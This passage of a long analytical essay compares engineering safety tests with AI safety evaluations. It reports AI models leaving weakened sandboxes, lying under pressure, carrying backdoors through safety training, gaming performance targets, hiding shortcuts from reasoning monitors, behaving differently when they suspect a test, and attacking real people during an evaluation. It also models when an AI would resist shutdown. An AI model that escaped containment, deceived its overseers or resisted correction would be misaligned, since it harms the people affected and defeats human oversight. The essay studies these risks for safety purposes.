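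So Nielsen's general point holds, but the fallout is a better example of it than the lithium. The Nevada explosion was too small to send coral into the stratosphere, and its results couldn't show how fast the coral would fall.

### A test cabin that was too strong

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke apart near Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another broke apart near Naples after about 900. The two crashes killed 56 people. Yet a cabin section had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles in the manufacturer's tests before it cracked.

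The section was full size, so the square-cube law didn't cause the error. Engineers had earlier tested the same section's strength at up to twice the normal pressure. That stretched the metal around the window corners so far that it didn't spring fully back. When they released the pressure, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched areas, which slowed crack growth in the later test. The airliners in service had never been overloaded that much. Fatigue life also varies widely between apparently identical parts, so testing a single cabin section could not have shown how early the weakest aircraft might fail.

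Investigators at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. Water stores very little energy under pressure, so when the cabin failed, the pieces stayed together well enough to examine. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including roughly 1,230 real ones. The designers had expected it to last for at least 10,000.

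### A small test that was too pessimistic

Small tests can also make a machine look more dangerous than it is. If a large pipe bursts in a water-cooled reactor, most of the water escapes as steam, and an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel overheats. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated this kind of accident on Semiscale, a small model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe, and almost none of it reached the heaters.

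The US Atomic Energy Commission replied that semiscale was a poor copy of a power reactor. A small vessel has much more wall for each litre of water, so its hot walls boil off a larger share of the water the pumps deliver. The water also has to fall through a narrow gap around the core, where steam can more easily hold it back. Critics, including the physicist Henry Kendall, answered that nobody had shown the system would work at full size either. The Commission had good reasons to distrust the test but no better one to replace it. After long public hearings, it set stricter rules in 1973, including a limit of about 1,200°C for the metal tubes around the fuel.

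A better test came in December 1978 at LOFT, a 50-megawatt reactor that engineers had built in Idaho to drain on purpose. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel tubes peaked at about 520°C. In a second test, at higher power, they reached about 640°C. LOFT had only about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial reactor, so the tests didn't fully settle whether emergency cooling would work in one. But in the 1980s German engineers built a full-size model of a reactor vessel, without nuclear fuel, and found that emergency water could pour down the side away from the break while steam rushed out of the other side. Semiscale's narrow gap had left much less room for the water and steam to separate.

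### What limited the damage

| Case | Why the smaller or earlier test misled | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Langley's aircraft | A known scaling law: stress rises with size | The launch was over water |
| Hanford B | A new process: xenon builds up at high power | Spare fuel tubes, and a fault that stopped the reaction |
| Bravo's fallout | A new process: coarse debris falls quickly from a huge high cloud | Evacuation, after people had been exposed |
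| Comet | An unrepresentative test: an overload had made the cabin last longer | Grounding the fleet, after 56 deaths |
| Semiscale | An unrepresentative test: narrow passages and too much hot wall | The error was on the safe side |

Bravo's yield doesn't fit any of these causes, because nobody knows why the forecast was wrong.

A safety margin can protect against a danger that nobody has identified, but only if it is added to the quantity that turns out to matter. Hanford's spare tubes provided that kind of margin. Bravo's planners also added margins by counting fallout for twelve hours instead of six, including smaller particles and widening the danger zone. These did not make up for a cloud several times wider than the one in their model.

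Increasing power gradually worked for Fermi because the pile responded within minutes, his instruments showed the response, and he could push a rod back in. It would not have worked at Bikini, where nobody could stop the explosion halfway. The Comet's designers did gain experience gradually, but cracks were growing unseen around the windows, so each flight that seemed to add evidence of safety also used up some of the aircraft's remaining life.

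Some of the mistakes were also reversible. Hanford's operators shut down their reactor and loaded more fuel, and the authorities grounded the Comet until engineers had found the fault. The exposure at Rongelap could not be reversed, because the islanders had breathed in the fallout before anyone measured it.

These cases rate "partial" for study on precursors, because engineers learned a great deal from small versions but often couldn't tell beforehand which findings would carry over. The governing laws also rate "partial", because mechanics and nuclear physics were well established but didn't lead anyone to look for xenon. The threat mechanism rates "partial" because engineers could describe a runaway reaction or a broken wing in detail but had not anticipated several of the failures that happened. Control by a small community is "partial" as well, since one wartime project ran the first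 American reactors while many firms built aircraft. None of the cases involved an adversary, so once engineers understood xenon or metal fatigue, they could design against it without expecting it to change in response.

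## Do safety findings on today's AI models hold for more capable ones?

Engineers who enlarged an aircraft or a reactor usually knew what else had changed. AI companies often change a new model's size, training material and scoring together, so comparing it with the previous model can show that safety improved but not why. Families of models that one developer trained in nearly the same way at different sizes better show the effect of size.

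### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Anthropic tested whether its Claude models stay inside a sandbox by running more than 1,800 scenarios in one it had deliberately weakened, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without escaping. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

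| Model | Scenarios with unauthorised use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Of 1,800 scenarios, 39% is about 700 and 3.1% is about 56. Mythos 5.2 is also more capable than earlier versions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz uses Anthropic's index to estimate that it is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. So a model can escape less often even as it becomes more capable.

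But Anthropic also changed the training between versions, so the drop doesn't show the effect of capability alone. Greater capability may have made escapes more likely, while better training reduced them by a larger amount. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need four models: a weaker and a stronger one trained the old way, and a similar pair trained the new way. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its low escape rate harder to interpret.

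The escape rate fell by almost half between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to lie.

A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm either. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic thought an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could be both its best-aligned model and the one whose failures were most dangerous. Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. The fall from 39% to 3.1% wouldn't change expected harm if each escape did about 13 times as much damage.

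### Properties that change with size

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were more prone to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemini and found that the effect of size depended on the model generation. Higher scores meant more sycophancy. In generation 2.5, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one (1.94 against 1.71), but in generation 3.0 it scored slightly better (1.46 against 1.53).

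Early tests also found that the largest models were the least truthful, because they were better at reproducing popular misconceptions. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of eight models built for research. Below a certain size, the models that reasoned better were less truthful, but above it both abilities improved together. This tradeoff did not appear at any size tested in Qwen3, a family whose developers had selected the training data more carefully.

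Some problems hardly exist in small models. In 2025 researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on 13 models and found that larger ones tended to become more broadly misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models and greatest in one with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The trend depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and one with 20 billion went against it. Someone who tested only the small models would have seen almost no effect, much as Fermi's first pile did not reveal the problem of xenon poisoning.

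Larger models can also become misaligned faster when trained on their own output. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on the models' own answers to harmful requests, given after a harmless cue, the word "Excellent". The increase in misalignment grew steadily with model size across six sizes, reaching about 65 percentage points on two tests in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Part of the difference arose because the smaller models complied with more harmful requests at the start, so they had less room to get worse.

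*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested agents under pressure to meet performance targets. Some large models broke rules that smaller models in the same family had followed, but the largest Qwen3.6 model was much safer than a smaller one. The paper suggests that a more capable model is better both at gaming a target and at seeing why it shouldn't, and that its behavior depends on whether it gives more weight to the target or to the reasons not to game it when it plans.

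### Newer models

A model's release date seems to predict its safety better than its size does. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. Newer models broke safety rules less often. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one. Size was more weakly correlated with violations, and Meta's Llama models still had high violation rates at 70 billion parameters.

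Progress was less steady when researchers attacked the models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a program evolved new prompts to draw harmful content from Google's Gemma models. It succeeded 19.0% of the time with Gemma 2, 33.7% with Gemma 3 and 12.3% with Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, these figures show at most whether the success rate rose or fell. But attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, so one model's known weaknesses were a poor guide to the next model's.

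*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families. Attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family overall and Pixtral the riskiest.

### How much work it takes to correct a larger model

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to turn these scattered results into something that researchers could extrapolate. For each problem, Canale assumed that

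effort needed = *a* × *N*^α

where *N* is the size of the model and the effort is the computing power needed to bring the problem below a fixed level. If the exponent α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. If it is above 1, corrections take up a growing share of a budget that rises in line with size.

Canale applied the same corrective training to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range.

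| Problem | Estimated α | Effort at 72 billion parameters compared with 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Risky inclinations that the model states | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, too uncertain to classify | 83 times |

All three estimated exponents are below 1, which is mildly encouraging. But for the first two problems, the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models, and Canale makes no claim about the leading commercial models.

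Trends from small models also deserve distrust for a mathematical reason. Suppose that correcting the smallest model takes 100 units of effort, with 99 spent on a problem that grows as the square root of model size and one on a problem that grows as size to the power 1.5. A model 100 times larger needs 990 + 1,000 = 1,990 units, about 20 times as much. Extending this trend gives about 40,000 units for a model 10,000 times larger than the smallest. It would actually need about a million, because the second problem, negligible in the smallest model, would account for nearly all the work.

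Canale proved that whenever the total is a sum of such power laws with different exponents, a trend fitted to smaller models underestimates the effort at larger sizes. If some problems level off or disappear as models grow, the trend can overestimate the effort instead.

### Models with planted flaws

Biologists tested their containment by putting a known mouse virus into weakened bacteria. AI researchers similarly train a known flaw into a model, then check whether their methods can find or remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use to study disease.

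In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Canale later planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Training on between 128 and 256 examples that included the trigger removed the backdoor, but it survived safety training without the trigger at four of the five sizes.

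These experiments can show that a safety method fails, because the researchers know the flaw is there. They provide weaker evidence that a method works, since an accidental flaw might be harder to find than a planted one. They also can't show how often ordinary training produces such flaws.

The way researchers plant the flaw can distort the results too. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. The training had also damaged the models. They scored only 86% as high as the original model on ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then trained new copies by a gentler method, and these had much less of this damage.

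They tried nine tools for uncovering the hidden rules. One of them, the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate calculations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Testing a good tool on damaged models could therefore make it look useless. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern after planting medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women.

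Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases part of its safety argument on how hard it is to produce subtly misaligned research models. If experts struggle to make such a model on purpose, ordinary training is presumably less likely to make one by accident. This inference is reasonable for models of the size the experts tried, but the insecure-code experiments suggest that some kinds of misalignment are much easier to produce in very large models.

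### Why a smooth loss curve doesn't settle the question

A language model's loss is its average penalty for predicting text badly in the first stage of training, and it falls very regularly as models grow. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the loss was roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of parameters, so doubling *N* cuts the loss by about 5%. Developers can use such a law to forecast a model's loss before training it.

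This average can hide a large change in rare situations. Suppose one text fragment in a million concerns a dangerous situation, and the probability the model gives to the right continuation of those fragments falls from 90% to 1%. The penalty on those fragments rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, but the average over all fragments rises by less than 0.000005.

Smooth progress on single steps can also produce a sudden change on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A complicated cyberattack could therefore go from almost impossible to likely within a few releases. Researchers could see this coming if they measured the separate steps rather than only complete attacks.

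The loss also describes the model before developers train it on ratings and scored tasks. That later training shapes much of how a model responds to people and rules, and two models with the same loss can behave very differently after it.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's mistakes are consistent or erratic, which the loss also doesn't reveal. They generally asked a model each question at least 30 times. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has high bias, and one whose answers vary between attempts has high variance.

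error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Across Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error fell steadily as size increased. Larger models' remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as erratic as smaller models' mistakes or more so, although that trend was noisy. Mistakes also became more erratic the longer the models reasoned.

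Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, a deliberate takeover is less likely than many people fear. But they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. A model could become more incoherent by this measure and still be consistent enough to carry out a harmful plan.

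### Is there a Reynolds number for AI?

Engineers can rely on the Reynolds number because it comes from the equations that govern moving air. AI has no such equations for aims or honesty, and nobody has found a number that lets researchers apply a small model's safety results to a large one. Size, computing power and loss help predict a model's abilities, but the results above show that none of them is enough to predict how safely it will behave.

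Researchers can still match some of the conditions a more capable system would face, such as a lower chance of failing if it tried to escape or resist. They can give a weaker model similar odds by making the obstacles easier to overcome, as Anthropic did when it weakened its sandbox. This is a bit like compressing the air in a wind tunnel so that it flows around a small model aircraft much as it would around a full-size one.

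A precursor can match a later system in one quantity and still differ in others. Langley's full-size aircraft carried no more weight per square metre of wing than his model did, and it still broke. A weaker AI model with an easy escape route may not understand what it could gain by escaping, while a stronger one may notice that the route is suspiciously easy. Advanced AI rates "partial" for study on precursors because plenty of precursors exist but nobody knows which findings will carry over.

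### Learning from each release

Supporters of gradual deployment think that if companies release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the previous one, the last one before the first dangerous system will closely resemble it. OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual releases would also give society time to adapt and let developers learn from experience.

Anthropic relies on a similar argument. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that much of the company's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from the model's similarity to earlier ones, which had shown no signs of intentional misbehaviour in widespread use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also draws on experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

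Small steps don't remove this problem. If each release had a 2% chance of bringing a dangerous change with no sign of it in earlier models, the chance of at least one such change in 20 releases would be 33%. Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos 5.2 mostly describes what has changed since the previous model. Mowshowitz thinks this is practical because new models appear so often, but he fears that the company will excuse each small change and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds.

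Developers also have to find a model's faults before they build more capable ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records and announced them in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company could still notify the victims and study what had gone wrong, as supporters of gradual deployment would expect. But it took about seven months to notice the January case, and by then it had built much more capable models.

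Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same standard of care would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people can learn from failures only while AI is too weak to take control. They think that testing a long series of weaker systems would still leave out the case that matters, the first system strong enough to take control, because nobody could correct a failure in that system. Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try".

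Good behaviour in earlier tests might not last, because an AI system gains from resisting a shutdown only if the attempt is less likely to fail than the shutdown is to happen. Suppose people have a 10% chance of shutting a system down, and three successive versions would fail 90%, 60% and 30% of the time if they resisted. All three do best to cooperate, but a fourth version that would fail only 5% of the time does best to resist. People could not infer the earlier versions' aims from their good behaviour, because those versions would have cooperated whether their aims were harmful or good.

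This reasoning assumes that the system judges its chances well and breaks rules only when it benefits from doing so. Today's models are clumsier, and people have discovered cases where they cheated or left their sandboxes, which gave researchers warning. If models' judgement improves, such warnings might become rarer, and a fall in misbehaviour could then mean either that the models were safer or that they were more careful about when to misbehave.

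The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, set out an intermediate view in a December 2025 talk. He summarised the book's main argument roughly as follows. Current methods give an AI system a mix of strange drives that happened to score well in training. The world that would best satisfy those drives would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could take control and create it.

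Carlsmith finds the strange drives plausible, but he doesn't think disaster follows from them. A system with such drives will behave oddly in some new situations, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it did so in the situations that matter and in a way that involved seizing power. For example, someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, although people still see a gorilla. The classifier is alien in this sense, but that alone isn't enough to predict which other pictures it will get wrong.

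Carlsmith also thinks the argument sets the wrong standard. An AI system with unlimited power over the world might need nearly perfect values, but companies are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely and let people correct them. He knows of no good argument that a small flaw in such a system's aims would make it unwilling to accept correction. He concedes that it is hard to build a system that pursues long-term goals persistently and creatively but never by seizing power.

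In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith also questioned whether people have to reach a critical try at all. A single AI system might be able to take control alone, or many systems might be able to do so only by acting together. People could try to avoid giving AI some of these opportunities, for example by making it hard for systems to coordinate.

### Evidence that would favour each view

Carlsmith complains that some people treat each alignment failure as evidence of danger but learn nothing from successes. Suppose a pessimistic theory predicts serious trouble in 50% of new models and an optimistic one predicts it in 10%. One troubled model multiplies the odds favoring the pessimistic theory by five. But each untroubled model divides those odds by 1.8 (90% ÷ 50%), so three untroubled models would more than cancel the effect of the troubled one.

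Findings on today's models help decide between theories only when the theories predict different behaviour. Both Yudkowsky and his critics can expect a system to behave well when it knows it would fail to take control, so more examples of such behaviour should change few minds. Tests in which a model has a believable chance to gain power are more informative.

The case for gradual deployment would be stronger if researchers could repeatedly predict such results before testing the next model, as Fermi predicted each neutron count. They would need to predict correctly when a model was much larger than the last, and when it believed the opportunity was real. It would also help to explain the good behaviour from the network's internal workings and show that the behaviour didn't depend on the model's chances of success.

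Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models behaved well up to some level of ability and then suddenly began to seek power. A model that cooperated when resistance looked hopeless and resisted when it looked easy would be even stronger evidence. Researchers could still learn from either result if it came from a model too weak to take control.

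## What changes when the danger can respond to the precautions?

Xenon built up in Hanford's reactor whether or not anyone was measuring it. An AI system that cooperated only while resistance looked hopeless would be a different kind of danger, because its good behaviour would depend on the precautions.

Unlike a storm, a saboteur looks for a bridge's weakest part. An AI system might also act differently because people are testing it, even without a human opponent. Engineers' usual methods work well against storms but much less well against saboteurs or machines that react to tests.

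### Why averages fail against an opponent

Engineers who design against natural forces rely on averages and safety factors. They estimate the load a structure will meet and build it to carry more. An airliner's wing must usually withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. A stronger wing doesn't cause stronger gusts, so the extra strength makes up for some of the engineers' mistakes.

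An opponent can choose the conditions, which changes the calculation:

risk from nature = sum of (chance of each situation × harm in that situation)

risk from an opponent = greatest harm in any situation the opponent can find and bring about

Suppose a system works in 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely situations and fails in the last one. If situations arise at random, it fails on average once in 10,000 uses, but an opponent who discovers the bad situation can make it fail every time. A thousand random tests would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Strengthening the system elsewhere doesn't help either, because the opponent can keep exploiting the same flaw.

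### A code-breaking method for a machine nobody had

Cryptographers always design against opponents, and in the case of quantum computers they started decades before the dangerous machine existed.

Many of the codes that protect the internet rely on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. In the RSA system, a public key contains a number, typically 617 digits long, that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who worked out the primes could read the messages. In 1994 the best known methods for ordinary computers would have taken far too long to find them, but that year Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could do it quickly.

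His algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it can take the powers of a number such as 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat, so the pattern has a length of 4. Half that length gives the exponent 2, and 7² is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, which gives the two primes. For a 617-digit number the pattern is too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can find its length efficiently.

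No machine could run Shor's algorithm when he discovered it in 1994, and by 2001 researchers had only managed to factor 15 with it. But cryptographers could check every step on paper and see which codes would fail. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals for codes that could resist quantum computers. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

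Nobody could say when a quantum computer large enough to break RSA encryption would arrive, partly because estimates of the required size kept changing. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, its basic units, to break a typical RSA key. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million by improving the method.

### Mosca's rule

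An opponent can start an attack before there is a quantum computer that can break the encryption, by intercepting encrypted messages now and storing them to decrypt later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes attackers already do this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to switch to new codes. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to switch, and *z* the years until someone has a machine that can break the old code. It is time to act if

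*x* + *y* > *z*

British guidance asks large organisations to finish switching by 2035, about nine years from now. Suppose a hospital follows that timetable, its records must stay secret for ten years, and the machine arrives in twelve years, at the end of 2038. Then *x* + *y* is 10 + 9, or 19, well above 12. Records sent just before the hospital switches in 2035 should stay secret until 2045, but an attacker who stored them could read them seven years early. The hospital would have to finish switching within two years to avoid this. If records must stay secret for thirty years, it is already too late to protect any sent under the old code, but switching would still protect later ones.

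Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are different because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. But some devices have the signature check built into their hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants buyers to give such equipment priority, since it may be impossible to update after purchase. If a device will be used for twenty years, those twenty years take the place of *x*.

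The rule depends heavily on *z*, which should be the time until someone can break the code by any method, because opponents will use whichever works first. A new idea can shorten that time suddenly. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the codes that protect the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the NIST standards don't share the weaknesses, but both companies moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

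### Breaking HAWK before anyone relied on it

Nobody has proved that the new codes are unbreakable. Cryptographers trust a code when many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and they assume that the enemy knows the whole design except the key. NIST ran its selection this way. In 2022, researchers broke two candidates that had survived years of study. One researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

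HAWK was a candidate for a later US standard for digital signatures, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, Anthropic described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no users were harmed.

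Cryptographers measure a code's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits makes a code far more than twice as easy to break. Breaking a code with 128 bits of strength takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps, which would take ten billion billion years on a machine that does a trillion steps a second. At 64 bits, the same machine would need about seven months. A safety factor of a million, which would be enormous in aircraft design, is equivalent to only 20 bits.

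Testing of this kind finds real flaws because a friendly expert does what an enemy would do. It is less useful for showing that a system is safe, since two years of failed attacks on HAWK were a poor guide to what happened when a stronger attacker tried.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on two of the 2024 standards. It beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, so the standards remain safe in practice. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of mathematical problems behind both standards. MeriTalk notes that security experts also want organisations to be able to replace one code with another quickly. It makes sense to plan for a precaution to stop working when there is an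 opponent, whereas an engineer would rarely design a bridge so that its steel could be swapped every few years.

### Messages to listeners who may not exist

Astronomers still disagree about whether to send messages into space, and they don't know whether any hostile civilisation exists to receive them. Supporters of sending messages say that other civilisations could probably detect Earth's radio signals anyway, so keeping quiet gains little. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages, but according to AI Impacts, nobody adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more.

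Experience is unlikely to settle whether sending messages to extraterrestrials is safe. In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The earliest possible reply is about 50,000 years off, so the silence since then isn't evidence that the message was safe.

| Feature | Quantum-resistant cryptography | Messages to extraterrestrials |
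|---|---|---|
| Specified threat mechanism | Present: Shor's algorithm sets out every step | Partial: astronomers can calculate who could detect a signal, but not what a listener would do |
| Known governing laws | Partial: theory predicts what the algorithm can break, but nobody can prove the new codes secure | Absent |
| Adversary | Present | Partial: nobody knows whether one exists |
| Small controlling community | Absent | Partial: few transmitters are powerful enough, but no single group controls them |
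| Study on precursors | Partial: experts can attack small versions of a code, but a new idea may break what old ones could not | Absent |

### Machines that recognise a test

An aircraft doesn't fly better when engineers are testing it unless somebody built it to. Volkswagen built about 11 million diesel cars to do better in tests, with software that recognised when an official emissions test was under way and cut pollution until it ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal American limit of nitrogen oxides, which researchers noticed by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training might produce similar behaviour in an AI without anyone intending it.

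To respond to a test, a model must first be able to tell that people are, or may be, testing it. This ability is called evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

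Anthropic made a narrower measurement in November. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2, 36% with Opus 5.5, 35% with Mythos 5.1 and 32% with Opus 5.

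Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The criticism in cheema's essay is that Anthropic gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A simple equation shows why this matters:

observed failure rate = (*a* × *s*) + ((1 − *a*) × *u*)

Here *a* is the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, *s* is its failure rate when it does, and *u* is its failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose researchers observe a failure rate of 3%, about as often as Mythos 5.2 left Anthropic's weakened sandbox. If suspicion makes no difference, *u* is also 3%. If the model never fails when it is suspicious, *u* is about 5% when *a* is 43%, but 75% when *a* is 96%. The 75% figure is an extreme case and not an estimate for any real model. It shows that a low failure rate can be weak evidence of safety when a model nearly always suspects a test and nobody knows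 how suspicion affects its failure rate.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

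According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of improved training or the models knowing they were being evaluated. If the developer and a government laboratory can't separate these explanations, outsiders are unlikely to do so from published scores.

One remedy is to make tests harder to tell apart from real work. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic is working on this, but the company admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. Anthropic also warns that a model could do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities and so look safer than it is.

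Another approach is to reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested, without changing the test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent this suspicion, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. This gives a rough estimate of *u*, provided the researchers found the right signals.

### A penalty that changed the words

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other programs to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Google accidentally showed how easily this evidence can change when, in a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the safety work on Google's newest model, including a review of that run.

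The fuller account quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) is more worrying than a drop in mentions alone. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

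Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If the total grew by 26%, it took 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who counted only the tell-tale words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so it can't show how common the effect is. Google takes the effect seriously enough to avoid training its models directly against the programs that monitor them, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his review *Gemini 4 Argon*.

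Mowshowitz also finds evidence both for and against the idea that evaluation awareness affects Argon's behaviour. In one passage he quotes, the model rejected sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was good, but the stated reason would not apply where no researcher was likely to look.

### Do these fears project human nature onto machines?

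In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. People have that drive because their ancestors were social animals that competed for rank. A machine has no such ancestry, so on this view it is a mistake to call it an adversary just because it is intelligent.

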